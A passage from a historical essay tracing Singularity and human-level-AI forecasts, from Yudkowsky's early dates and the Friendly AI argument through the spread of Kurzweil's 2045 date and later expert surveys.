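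The bulletin also shows how small the organization was. Tyler Emerson, its new executive director, was only its second full-time employee. The team that would build the AI had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The Institute was looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts, all of which would go towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. Its listed donations for March and April came to about $9,000, most of it from one person. At that rate it would raise about $55,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the sum Yudkowsky had thought would give him a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005. Development of Flare, a programming language for the Institute's seed AI, had ended in 2003, according to Timelines.

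Yudkowsky's December 2004 post puts the requirement as an order of events. Somebody had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a self-improving program that races out of control. He thought neither was easy, but the careless version was easier. Let A be the year in which the first careless project would succeed and F the year in which a careful one would. Humanity survives, on this view, only if

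F < A.

A forecast of the Singularity gives only the year in which either Friendly AI or a catastrophe first occurs, so a prediction of 2030 is compatible with either.

This is why faster computers could be bad news. One item in the bulletin advertises an essay on why Moore's law is "no friend to Friendly AI research". In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky had described how hardware can make up for a lack of understanding. He noted that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining vastly more moves, and he proposed a "brute-force" seed AI that would compensate for its stupidity by searching much more widely on nanotechnological computers. At the time, this was his best rescue plan in case nanotechnology came first. Once he worried about a seed AI's goals, the same shortcut became the main danger. With enough hardware, a programmer can make a program powerful without understanding why it works, but keeping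 its goals good requires a theory that hardware does not supply.

Suppose, for illustration, that the theory of Friendliness takes until 2025 regardless of how fast computers improve, and that a brute-force AI needs computers 10,000 times as powerful as those of 2004. If computing power doubles every two years, the brute-force AI becomes possible in about 2031, and Friendly AI comes first by more than five years. If it doubles every year, the brute-force AI becomes possible in about 2017. The Singularity then comes eight years sooner than it would with the slower doubling, but if the brute-force AI destroys everyone, a good outcome never comes. Kurzweil would count the faster doubling as progress toward both the Singularity and a good outcome.

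The example assumes that faster hardware does nothing for the careful project. That is too strong, because a Friendly AI also needs hardware to run on, and its designers might learn from experiments. But the Institute had said it was waiting for theory, and better computers would do little for a theory that existed mostly in one researcher's head.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe a related danger that they call "computing overhang". If hardware keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence remain out of reach, whoever discovers them can immediately run them on a huge supply of cheap computers. The transition from human to machine control could then be very sudden. Waiting for the theory gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but if hardware keeps improving during the delay, people will have less time to react when AI arrives.

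The Institute still proposed, in the bulletin's question-and-answer section, to accelerate the Singularity by accelerating AI and to protect it by making AI Friendly. These aims made sense together as long as the Institute expected to build the first AI itself. That was a lot to expect of an organization with two confirmed team members, and every general advance in AI that it encouraged would also help its less careful competitors.

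### Voss and Goertzel

Other people building general AI at the time also gave dates for it. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur whose company was trying to develop one, forecast in 2007 that human-level AI was less than ten years away and probably less than five. According to AI Impacts, he thought that other researchers were following unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Both 2012 and 2017 passed without human-level AI.

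Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente was working on another design, spoke at the 2006 TransVision conference in Helsinki about reaching a positive Singularity in ten years, "if we really, really try". His target of 2016, like Yudkowsky's target of 2005, was conditional. Because Goertzel stated no budget or number of staff, no failure could count against his claim, and he could fairly say afterwards that nobody had tried on the scale he meant. Yudkowsky's figure of a hundred million dollars a year was specific enough that someone could have tested his claim.

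Voss's reasoning closely resembles Yudkowsky's main reason in January 2001. Each man believed that the field was slow because it was doing things the hard way, and that he knew an easier way. An inventor may well know something that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check this until the machine works.

Goertzel's history with the Institute also shows how the 2004 policy worked in practice. According to Timelines, he became its director of research in 2007, and a grant from the Institute helped found OpenCog, his open-source AI project, the following year. The Institute had no finished theory of Friendliness by then. Perhaps the policy did not apply because the Institute did not think OpenCog was powerful enough to be dangerous, but that would have been a judgement about how far away human-level AI was. The Institute later moved away from OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

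### What Yudkowsky thought went wrong

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes every target date from 2021 to the range he gave in January 2002. He adds that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

In May 2006 Yudkowsky explained on SL4 why he had changed his mind about forecasting. He said he had learned only in 2003 about the research on heuristics and biases, the systematic errors people make in judging probabilities, and then "had to throw out all my futurism" and start again. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people from trying to predict when one would arrive.

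One of these errors, the conjunction fallacy, is judging a story more likely because it has more detail. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because relations end in every case where both events happen.

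Yudkowsky used this against Kurzweil, whose 2005 book he thought included "far, far too many details to be true". For example, he said, someone is more likely to create AI than to create AI by reverse engineering the brain. He admitted that one could make the same complaint about a physics textbook, so he ought to refute a particular detail. But his example was a good one, since language models were later created without reverse engineering the brain.

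The criticism applies more strongly to his own scenario for 8 January 2008. That scenario required a worldwide custom of donating computing power, a sympathetic organization to run it, a working seed AI, a nanotechnology laboratory in a basement, and several more steps in the right order on the same morning. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is only 11%. He had called the scenario a hope and was not claiming it was probable, but its vividness could easily make 2008 seem more plausible than it was.

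Garfinkel is not satisfied with these disavowals, arguing that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mainly explains why he was slow to see the danger of AI and does not deal with his failed forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team. Yudkowsky partly addressed this in the 2006 post, because he threw out all his futurism, which must include the dates. But he did not go through the dates there or say which assumptions had failed. Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Readers who replied to him pointed out that Yudkowsky had been about twenty and had described the 2001 estimate as only a guess. These are good reasons to be lenient about the author, but the predictions were still wrong, and one reader answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from a person's record.

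Yudkowsky later wrote about himself as "a certain teenaged futurist" who made his own predictions about AI. He says that almost nobody put probability distributions on such things in 1999, and that it would be unfair to hold a nineteen-year-old to later standards. But he had written in his plan of 2000 that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", and he gave percentages for nanotechnology on the same principle. He was 95% sure of a range that turned out to be wrong. He already knew that forecasts should be expressed as probabilities, so his mistake must have been trusting his reasons too much.

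Yudkowsky now considers naming years harmful to clear thinking and suspects that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions. Long before this, the Institute had stopped naming a year. Its *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) opens by admitting that the Institute does not know exactly when an intelligence explosion will occur, and treats AI as mainly a software problem that needs new insight. In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky described what he would do about AI if he ran a government, and said that even the researchers on his ideal project would be "working to an unknown deadline".

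## How the dates spread, and how 2045 came to stand out

By 2004 the Singularity Institute had stopped naming a year, but transhumanists could still find plenty of dates on mailing lists and websites and in magazines. Which dates they saw depended on where they looked. In some places people attacked a forecast within hours, while in others it stayed unchanged for years.

### The mailing lists

Dates were hardest to defend on the Extropians' list, where any subscriber could reply the same day and a web archive kept every message with its author's name and time sent. The archive let a member confront Yudkowsky in January 2002 with a range he had given a year earlier. Hanson also put fifteen messages from the 1998 debate on his own website, as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

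Jim Fehlinger, the list member who noticed that Yudkowsky's date kept getting closer, was a sympathetic reader. In *What's in store for 2008?* (Fehlinger, 2001), he recalls that he had already read Vinge's novels and Moravec, but Yudkowsky's 1997 web articles were the first to persuade him that the Singularity might come within his lifetime. He tried to pass the idea on to other programmers, mostly without success.

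Fehlinger tested the new date of 2008 by writing down what he expected of that year without any surprises, including desktop computers running at 10 gigahertz with gigabytes of memory. He decided that such hardware would be too crude for real intelligence, even if every computer on the planet were linked. Only a breakthrough such as molecular or quantum computing would change his mind, and he doubted that anyone could manufacture the results cheaply by 2008. Desktop processors ran at about 3 gigahertz that year, so he was too optimistic about hardware, but he was right to doubt that the Singularity would arrive by then.

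Other members distrusted dates in general. In October 1997 one of them complained that people like to place the wonders they predict "safely in the 20-30 year period", where nobody can foresee much. Yudkowsky replied by asking how safe 2008 was, so he was already using that year two years before he wrote his scenario for it. In October 2000 another member called it foolish to say that an intelligence explosion would happen before a given time, since it might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. Someone answered that this was too harsh, because people could still assign probabilities.

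A year later Eugene Leitl joked that forecasters who choose 2040 or 2050 can escape embarrassment by moving into an old people's home or "the dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies. The joke works only if readers knew people who gave such dates, so forecasts for the 2040s were familiar on the list in 2001. They were one option among several, and some members thought them timid.

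SL4, Yudkowsky's own list, took its name from "Shock Level 4", his label for people comfortable with the most extreme ideas about the future. Its members had less need to argue about whether the Singularity was coming, and spent much of their time discussing how to make it safe. Yudkowsky wrote there in December 2004 that Friendly AI had to come before a careless self-improving program, but he didn't give a year.

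### Websites, a bulletin and a conference

KurzweilAI.net, which Kurzweil launched in early 2001, worked more like a magazine. He published his own essays and other people's, including some by critics such as Kapor. An essay could stay online for years with its numbers unchanged, and readers copied it elsewhere. In February 2001 J. R. Molloy pasted Kurzweil's summary of his coming book into an email to the Extropians, in case the original disappeared from the web. Kurzweil opened the summary by promising readers $40 trillion for understanding it, and one member admitted that the promise had caught his interest.

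Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity in that summary included no year. At the start of his longer essay the next month, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that machines would surpass human intelligence "within a few decades" and that this would lead to the Singularity. The exact years he gave, such as 2023 and 2049, were for the power of a $1,000 computer.

The Singularity Institute emailed a bulletin every two months. In the May 2004 issue, Emerson gave no date for the Singularity, but he reported the Institute's best guess that AI would arrive before direct connections between brains and computers. He also quoted a passage from Kurzweil's 2001 essay about how people react to new technology, which contained no forecast. The Institute's main publicity effort that summer was *3 Laws Unsafe*, a website timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* and meant to make people doubt that a few fixed rules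 could keep robots moral.

The same bulletin announced TransVision 2004, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, which the Institute sponsored and which was held at the University of Toronto from 6 to 8 August. The seven listed speakers included Steve Mann, who built wearable computers, the performance artist Stelarc, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned against ageing. Of the seven, only Bostrom had published a well-known estimate of when superintelligence would arrive. The conference brought different transhumanist circles together, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it focused on a particular predicted year.

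People who shared de Grey's interest in extending life discussed it on the online forum of the Immortality Institute, which Bruce Klein founded in 2002. In 2004 the organization published *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, a collection of essays that included work by de Grey and Kurzweil. People whose main aim was to avoid death had a strong interest in when the Singularity would come, because they wanted to live until then, but this did not lead them to agree on a year.

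People outside these circles were also starting to hear of the idea. *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), a September post on the community weblog MetaFilter, linked to a *Popular Science* article about whether the Singularity left science fiction unable to see ahead. The post described the Singularity as a black hole in the Extropian worldview and gave no date. One commenter, who had heard the novelist Bruce Sterling speak on the subject, complained that nobody clearly defined it.

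### The years in circulation from 2003 to 2005

Vinge republished his 1993 essay in the magazine *Whole Earth* in 2003, with new comments, and wrote that he still found his range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable. In April 2004 the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way repeated the hardware dates from Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

A year later the novelist Cory Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil for *Thought Experiments* in Asimov's Science Fiction (2005). Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse engineer the brain in about twenty years. He said that by 2049 machines would have about a billion times the thinking capacity of all human brains. He also called the Singularity "gradual, smooth", with many small steps adding up to a great leap, unlike the five-hour takeover in Yudkowsky's scenario.

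A beginners' FAQ that Jan-Willem Bats posted in July 2005 predicted strong AI "well before 2030". The prediction survives because Jed (2006) linked to the FAQ in a blog post, *How's that Singularity coming along?* Jed also links to a humorous guide by the novelist Charles Stross, who put human-level AI just after 11:14 a.m. on Sunday 16 July 2017. Stross was making fun of false precision, but Yudkowsky had also once given a time of day, 2 p.m., for the end of the human era.

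Kurzweil's book came out in September 2005, and the press picked up its main date within weeks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, from October, dates the Singularity's arrival to "around 2045". In a New York talk on 30 November, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), Kurzweil said he expected that in 2029 machines would combine the subtlety of human intelligence with the strengths of computers.

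| When | Who and where | Year given | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Vinge, in *Whole Earth* | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence |
| April 2004 | A blogger, repeating Kurzweil | 2023 | $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain |
| April 2004 | The same blogger | 2049 | $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains |
| May 2004 | Emerson, in the Institute's bulletin | None | Smarter-than-human intelligence |
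| December 2004 | Yudkowsky, on SL4 | None | Friendly AI, or a careless AI first |
| April 2005 | Kurzweil, in Asimov's Science Fiction | 2049 | Machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains |
| July 2005 | Bats, in an online FAQ | Well before 2030 | Strong AI |
| September 2005 | Kurzweil, in his book | 2029 | A machine passes the Turing test |
| September 2005 | Kurzweil, in his book | 2045 | The Singularity |
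| November 2005 | Kurzweil, at the Council on Foreign Relations | 2029 | Machines with the full range of human intelligence |

This is a small sample, and six of its ten rows give Kurzweil's dates. People who publish forecasts may also differ from those who only read them. Still, every date in the table for human-level or greater intelligence is 2030 or earlier, and the dates in the 2040s are mostly for an enormous surplus of computing power. A prediction that machines would overtake people in the 2020s would have surprised transhumanists in 2004 less than a prediction of 2045.

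### The earliest use of 2045

None of the posts, essays and interviews from before September 2005 described so far gives 2045 as the year of the Singularity. The earliest dated use found is in Kurzweil's book, where he names the year in a passage headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity". The archives are very large, so an earlier mention may exist in a post that few people noticed. But if 2045 had been the community's shared date in 2004, it should have been easy to find.

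The April 2005 interview is the best evidence that the 2045 date was new. In it, Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach a billion times the capacity of humanity in 2049. He would soon date the same event to 2045 in his book. The 2049 date agrees with his 2001 essay, since the threshold is met in the year a $1,000 computer matches all human brains.

Kurzweil may have changed the date while finishing the book, or he may have given Doctorow the old date after changing it in the manuscript. Both are consistent with the book's copyright page, where the Library of Congress number begins with 2004. The publisher was therefore preparing the book by then, and a draft could have included 2045. But a date in an unpublished draft could not have spread through the mailing lists.

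Kurzweil left the older dates in place. The appendix still had 2049, and he republished the interview on KurzweilAI.net in January 2006, so 2049 was on his own website four months after the book came out. His first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library hosts online, is even less specific, saying that he expects the growth of technology to look almost vertical "before the middle of this century". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, a table of forecasts since 1950, lists his 2001 dates of 2023, 2049 and 2059 but leaves out 2045.

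### From the bestseller lists to a magazine cover

By the end of November 2005, the book was in its fourth printing and had been first on Amazon's lists for both science and philosophy. But buying the book did not make people remember 2045. Kurzweil didn't mention that year in his prepared remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations, as far as the transcript shows, though the audio has a short gap. Kurzweil, the source of transhumanism's best-known date, also told the audience that he disliked the word "transhumanist" because he thinks going beyond our limits is part of being human.

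In October 2006 Jed summarized the book without using 2045 either. He compared its 2029 date for human-level AI with Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. Because he used Vinge's definition of the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, he concluded that the two men did not disagree, although their dates were fifteen years apart on Kurzweil's definition.

The Singularity Institute no longer named a year itself, but it introduced new audiences to Kurzweil, who did. In May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with Kurzweil as the main speaker and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More also on the programme. The Summits continued until 2012.

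In 2008 even Aaronson, a sceptic, opened *The Singularity Is Far* by summing up Kurzweil's book as an argument about what would happen "by 2045, or somewhere around then". Film-makers also took up the subject. The profile *i robot* reports that *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival, which was held in April 2009, and that Kurzweil was himself producing another film based on the book.

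The 2045 date reached its largest audience in February 2011, when *Time* ran the cover headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article explained Kurzweil's criterion for the date, that computer intelligence would exceed human intelligence a billionfold. But far more people see a cover than read the article, and the headline was about immortality rather than computers.

The Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in the same month. He planned a series of artificial bodies, beginning with a robot that a person would control by thought around 2020. A later body would receive a transplanted brain, another would house a transferred personality in an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have hologram-like bodies. 2045 was Itskov's target, and he meant to raise money and recruit scientists to meet it. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, his plan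 did not involve the yearly output of computers or a comparison with all human brains, so either could come true without the other.

Material from 2005 and 2006 was still circulating years later. In 2017 the Irish government invited comments on a national planning framework that would run to 2040. *Ireland 2040 Submission from Gerard Corcoran* (Corcoran, 2017) contains a link to a visual timeline of Kurzweil's predictions and an eleven-year-old magazine feature about him, with no comment from Corcoran. Elon University's *Forward 150*, a timeline built from statements made in 2006 or earlier, lists the Singularity among developments for 2026 to 2045. That period includes the last few years of Vinge's predicted range as well as Kurzweil's date, so the listing is compatible with either prediction.

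On the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) asked whether the world was on course. The essay accepts the 2045 date but rejects the calculation behind it. In 2023, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had projected. By 2045, the essay expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ operations per second at the very most, and more probably 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶. Even the highest of these figures is a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil projected for the mid-2040s. The essay still treats the 2045 prediction as open, but redefines it, following Kurzweil's 2024 book, as people merging with AI through a brain–computer interface with millions of channels.

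### How the meaning changed

When Kurzweil introduced the date, he defined the Singularity by both a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and the billionfold threshold, which were hard to fit into one sentence of a news story. The Christian Science Monitor kept a version of the transformation, describing a time when progress "accelerates beyond our current ability to understand it", and left out the threshold. The summary was fair, but readers could not tell from it why the year was 2045 rather than 2035.

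The figure of a billion was also confusing, because Kurzweil used it for two different things. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, and an interviewer for ACM Ubiquity (2006), that information technology would become a billion times as powerful in 25 years, which means by about 2030. In the book, he predicted that machines would exceed humanity a billionfold in 2045. Someone who remembered only "a billion times" could attach it to either year.

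By 2017 Kurzweil himself was describing the threshold differently. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes remarks in which the billionfold gain is in people's own intelligence, so it depends on connecting computers to brains as well as on building the computers. He still gave a separate date, 2029, for machines with human-level intelligence.

Other people confused Kurzweil's two dates. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Is Coming Soon. Here's What It May Mean*, a notice of his 2024 book, says he predicted in 2005 that "by 2045, machines would become smarter than humans". That is close to what he had predicted for 2029, when he expected machines to reach the human level, but he had predicted a much larger change for 2045.

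Having attached the wrong event to 2045, the notice also wrongly says that Kurzweil has now brought the Singularity forward to 2029. He had already given 2029 as the date for human-level AI in his 2005 book and, three years earlier, in his bet with Kapor. Anyone who believes 2045 was his date for AI surpassing us will read his old forecast for 2029 as a new and more urgent one.

### Did Kurzweil change the date to 2039?

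John Clark (2025) makes a similar claim in *When will the singularity happen?*, posted on 7 November 2025 to ExI Chat, the successor to the Extropians' list. He writes that Kurzweil recently changed his prediction from 2045 to 2039 and that even 2039 is far too conservative, but he gives no source for the change.

Kurzweil's own statements do not support the 2039 date. He gave 2045 in 2005, repeated it in 2017, and kept it in his 2024 book and in an NZ Herald profile the week after the book appeared. He could have changed his mind in the sixteen months between the profile and Clark's post, but without a talk, interview or article in which he says 2039, there is no good reason to believe he did. Clark may have misremembered 2029, though this is a guess.

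Clark also compares forecasts of different events. To show that Kurzweil is too cautious, he quotes Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on when AI will be more capable than people, but he compares their forecasts with Kurzweil's date for a merger that multiplies human intelligence. This makes the disagreement look much larger than it is. Amodei, for example, guesses that AI will be broadly better than all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, two or three years before Kurzweil's comparable date of 2029.

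Clark also sent the post to other lists. On one of them, the Everything List, Russell Standish replied that Kurzweil's "15-20 years" was probably more accurate. Standish thought an AI would also have to improve its own hardware and control the means of production before the Singularity could happen. Nobody on that list asked where 2039 came from, and the replies soon turned to whether an AI would mind being switched off.

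### Why 2045 and not another year

Kurzweil's book was a bestseller and got more publicity than Vinge's essay, which was free online and which many transhumanists had read. That can explain only part of why 2045 stood out, because the same book also contains the dates 2023, 2029 and 2049. Kurzweil's fame and persistence can't fully explain it either, because he also promoted 2029 for decades and stressed it more in some talks.

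Calling 2045 the date of the Singularity probably did as much to make the year stand out as the sales of Kurzweil's book, because people wanted to know when the Singularity would come. In April 2005 Kurzweil was using 2049 for essentially the same event. That date was equally precise and only slightly further off, yet hardly anyone remembers it today. The main difference is that he put 2045 in the body of a bestseller and called it the date of the Singularity, while he left 2049 in an appendix and some older texts. The year 2029 was also in the body of the book, but he attached it to the Turing test.

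Giving a single year also helped Kurzweil's prediction stand out. Vinge thought the Singularity would probably come between 2005 and 2030, Bostrom gave a probability, and Yudkowsky changed his dates and then disowned them. They expressed more uncertainty than Kurzweil did, but a single year was easier to put on a magazine cover or, as Itskov did, in the name of an organization.

Many readers could also hope to live to 2045, since someone who was 40 when the book appeared would turn 80 that year. This may explain why the date appealed to people more than one in the 2080s would have. It doesn't explain why 2045 stood out more than 2029 or 2049, which most of them could hope to see too.

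The date 2045 probably remained useful because its meaning had become vague. Itskov could use it for artificial bodies, *Time* for immortality, and the Lifeboat Foundation for machines smarter than people, and none of them had to defend Kurzweil's figures for computing power. When hardware fell behind those figures, most people who quoted the date had no reason to notice.

Finally, the competing dates come before 2045. Yudkowsky's targets of 2005, 2008 and 2010 had all passed when the *Time* cover appeared. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is 2029, and Vinge's range ends in 2030, fifteen years before 2045.

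## What people answered when surveyed about dates

Most of the dates circulating in 2005 came from a few writers. Over the next few years, researchers and organizers also asked groups of people when machines would match or surpass humans. Common answers ranged from about 2030 to never, partly because some groups attracted optimists and others sceptics, and partly because the questions described different events.

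### Academics and enthusiasts

*A summary of AI surveys* (Grace, 2015) lists one of the earliest surveys, a 2005 survey by Bainbridge of 26 people in technology. Their median date for human-level AI was 2085, one of the latest from any survey. Kurzweil's book predicted 2029.

AI researchers were doubtful too. In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer project there that launched the field. One aim was to project where AI was going or should be going, according to *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006). The audience included all the living participants of the 1956 project, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. They voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless devices, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later reported some of the results.

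One question was when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, nine said within 25 years, fourteen said between 26 and 50 years, fifty said more than 50 years, and fifty said never. So 19% expected such machines by 2056, and at most nine people could have agreed with Kurzweil's date of 2029.

According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Muehlhauser cautioned that many of the voters behind this result were probably students, and that some may have thought "every aspect" of intelligence included consciousness. Two other votes support the second point. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 46% said within 50 years and only 14% said never. For understanding the brain's basic operations, the figures were 49% and 21%. Fewer people voted on these questions,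 but the drop was too small to explain the difference from the earlier result. Some of the audience must have thought that a machine could simulate human thought and still lack some aspect of human intelligence.

A year later Bruce Klein, the founder of the Immortality Institute, got a much more optimistic result when he asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" About half of the 888 answers were before 2050. Klein was then at Novamente and the Singularity Institute, which both wanted to build such an AI. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes his respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes them as mostly AI optimists.

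Klein's 888 respondents were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a sample of that size, about three percentage points, does not apply. More answers from the same circle would only have measured that circle's opinion more precisely. Published summaries place his median only somewhere between 2030 and 2050, which is compatible with both the last year of Vinge's range and 2045.

### Three milestones at the AGI conference

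Klein's question did not define "human-level". Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel instead asked about specific achievements when they surveyed people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Washington in March 2009. AGI means AI that is not limited to one kind of task. Twenty-one people answered, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked at companies or independent research organizations. One was a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

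The median respondent gave a 50% chance that an AI would match a third grader by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The median date for a 10% chance was 2020 for all three. The median date for a 90% chance was 2075 for the first two and 2100 for the research.

The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, although these dates suggest that AI would first pass a third-grade exam, then pass the Turing test, and then do Nobel-quality work. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. One thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass for a person. Another warned that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. The warning was a good one, since language models later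 did well on exams.

The survey's 2045 refers to a machine doing Nobel-quality science, a separate milestone that could come many years before or after Kurzweil's billionfold threshold. The matching year also doesn't independently confirm Kurzweil's prediction, because his book had been out for more than three years and some respondents had probably read it.

Respondents at AGI-09 were also asked whether more money would bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had wanted a hundred million dollars a year, and Goertzel had said that ten years might be enough with a serious effort. The survey question proposed $100 billion a year of extra funding, although a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that this changed respondents' dates by only a few years. Several thought that so much money might slow progress, because researchers would turn into administrators.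 Many believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people.

Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were sincere, because the respondents stood to gain from the money. The respondents may still have been wrong, since language models improved largely because companies paid for enormous amounts of computing, which few people at a small conference in 2009 planned to do.

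Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) concluded in *How long until human-level AI?* that human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration. That is a reasonable conclusion from 21 survey answers if "near term" means decades. The respondents disagreed much more about whether the result would be good. Four of them put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, regardless of whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AI to pass the Turing test.

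### How much a median hides

Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on machine intelligence that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. They received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress.

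| Chance of human-level AI | Earliest answer | A quarter of answers by | Median | Three quarters by | Latest year given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two further participants thought human-level AI was impossible, and three gave it less than a 90% chance of ever arriving.

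Participants disagreed widely about the date for even odds. The middle half of their answers in that row covers forty years, and the extremes are a thousand years apart. The column of medians shows that a typical participant was also uncertain. Someone who gave exactly 2028, 2050 and 2150 would put the chance of human-level AI by 2045 at about 41%, if the probability rises steadily between the first two dates, and would see a one in ten chance that it was still missing in 2150.

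The survey also asked about an event only a month away, the match that February between IBM's computer Watson and two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The median participant gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. A single result is weak evidence of how accurate that estimate was, but it suggests that people who thought a lot about machine intelligence were not wildly overconfident about what computers could do a month later.

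Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt". The participants had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions.

### Treder's poll and his case against predictions

Other attempts to collect opinions produced no usable date. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity and printed short comments from well-known scientists and technologists. Gordon Moore and the psychologist Steven Pinker were both sceptical. The editors chose the contributors, so the mix of believers and sceptics reflects their choices more than the views of scientists in general.

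The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, polled its readers in 2009. Mike Treder reported in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (2009) that only 6% agreed that a technological singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century". He was pleased, writing that his readers seemed healthily sceptical, even though anyone who followed transhumanist blogs and mailing lists might think that everybody there was convinced.

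Then a reader, Andrew Sisk, suggested that Treder had misread the poll, and Treder published a correction. The software did not report what share of readers agreed with each statement. It reported how often they chose that statement compared with the others on the list. To recover the figure Treder wanted, one would need to calculate

share of readers who agree = 6% × average number of statements each reader chose.

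The share of readers who thought a Singularity before mid-century was certain would be 30% if readers chose five statements on average, and 12% if they chose two. Treder could still rank the predictions by how believable his readers found them, but he could no longer say that few of them believed in an early Singularity.

Even the correct percentage would have been hard to interpret because the statement used the word "certain", so someone who thought a Singularity by 2050 was 90% likely should not have agreed with it. Treder acknowledged that many of the statements deliberately stressed certainty, because he found too much of it in these discussions. The poll could therefore have measured dogmatism, but not when readers expected the Singularity.

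Treder argued against making predictions on grounds independent of the poll. He said that governments, companies, regulation and funding all affect how technologies develop, so the course of a technology depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. He cited the futurist Jamais Cascio, who complained that leading proponents of the Singularity described the future in terms of computing power and left out politics and culture. Treder wanted the institute to study the past, follow current research, work through several possible scenarios and then press for policies that would make good outcomes more likely. He thought it should promote principles rather than any particular vision of the future.

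This is a good objection to Kurzweil's curves, but a weaker one to forecasting in general. A government that expects human-level AI in five years has reason to write rules now, while one that expects it in a century might sensibly spend the money on something else. Treder would also need at least rough probabilities for his scenarios to tell which deserved attention first. His argument supports giving a range of dates and saying which decisions could change it, as Yudkowsky had tried to do with the method he called "navigation".

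### Why the surveys agreed with one another

None of these surveys can establish what transhumanists expected in 2004. Klein's friends and Treder's readers are the closest groups, but Klein ran his poll two years after Kurzweil's book came out, and Treder ran his four years after.

The later surveys agree surprisingly well about when human-level AI will arrive. Grace found that in every survey that collected probabilities, the date given for a 10% chance fell in the 2020s, and in almost all of them the date for a 50% chance fell between 2040 and 2050. She thought this agreement was mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. She still counted it as some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have proved such surveys unreliable. Sandberg similarly suggested in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), a blog post about his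 own survey, that the people who answer such questions share "a fairly similar mental model".

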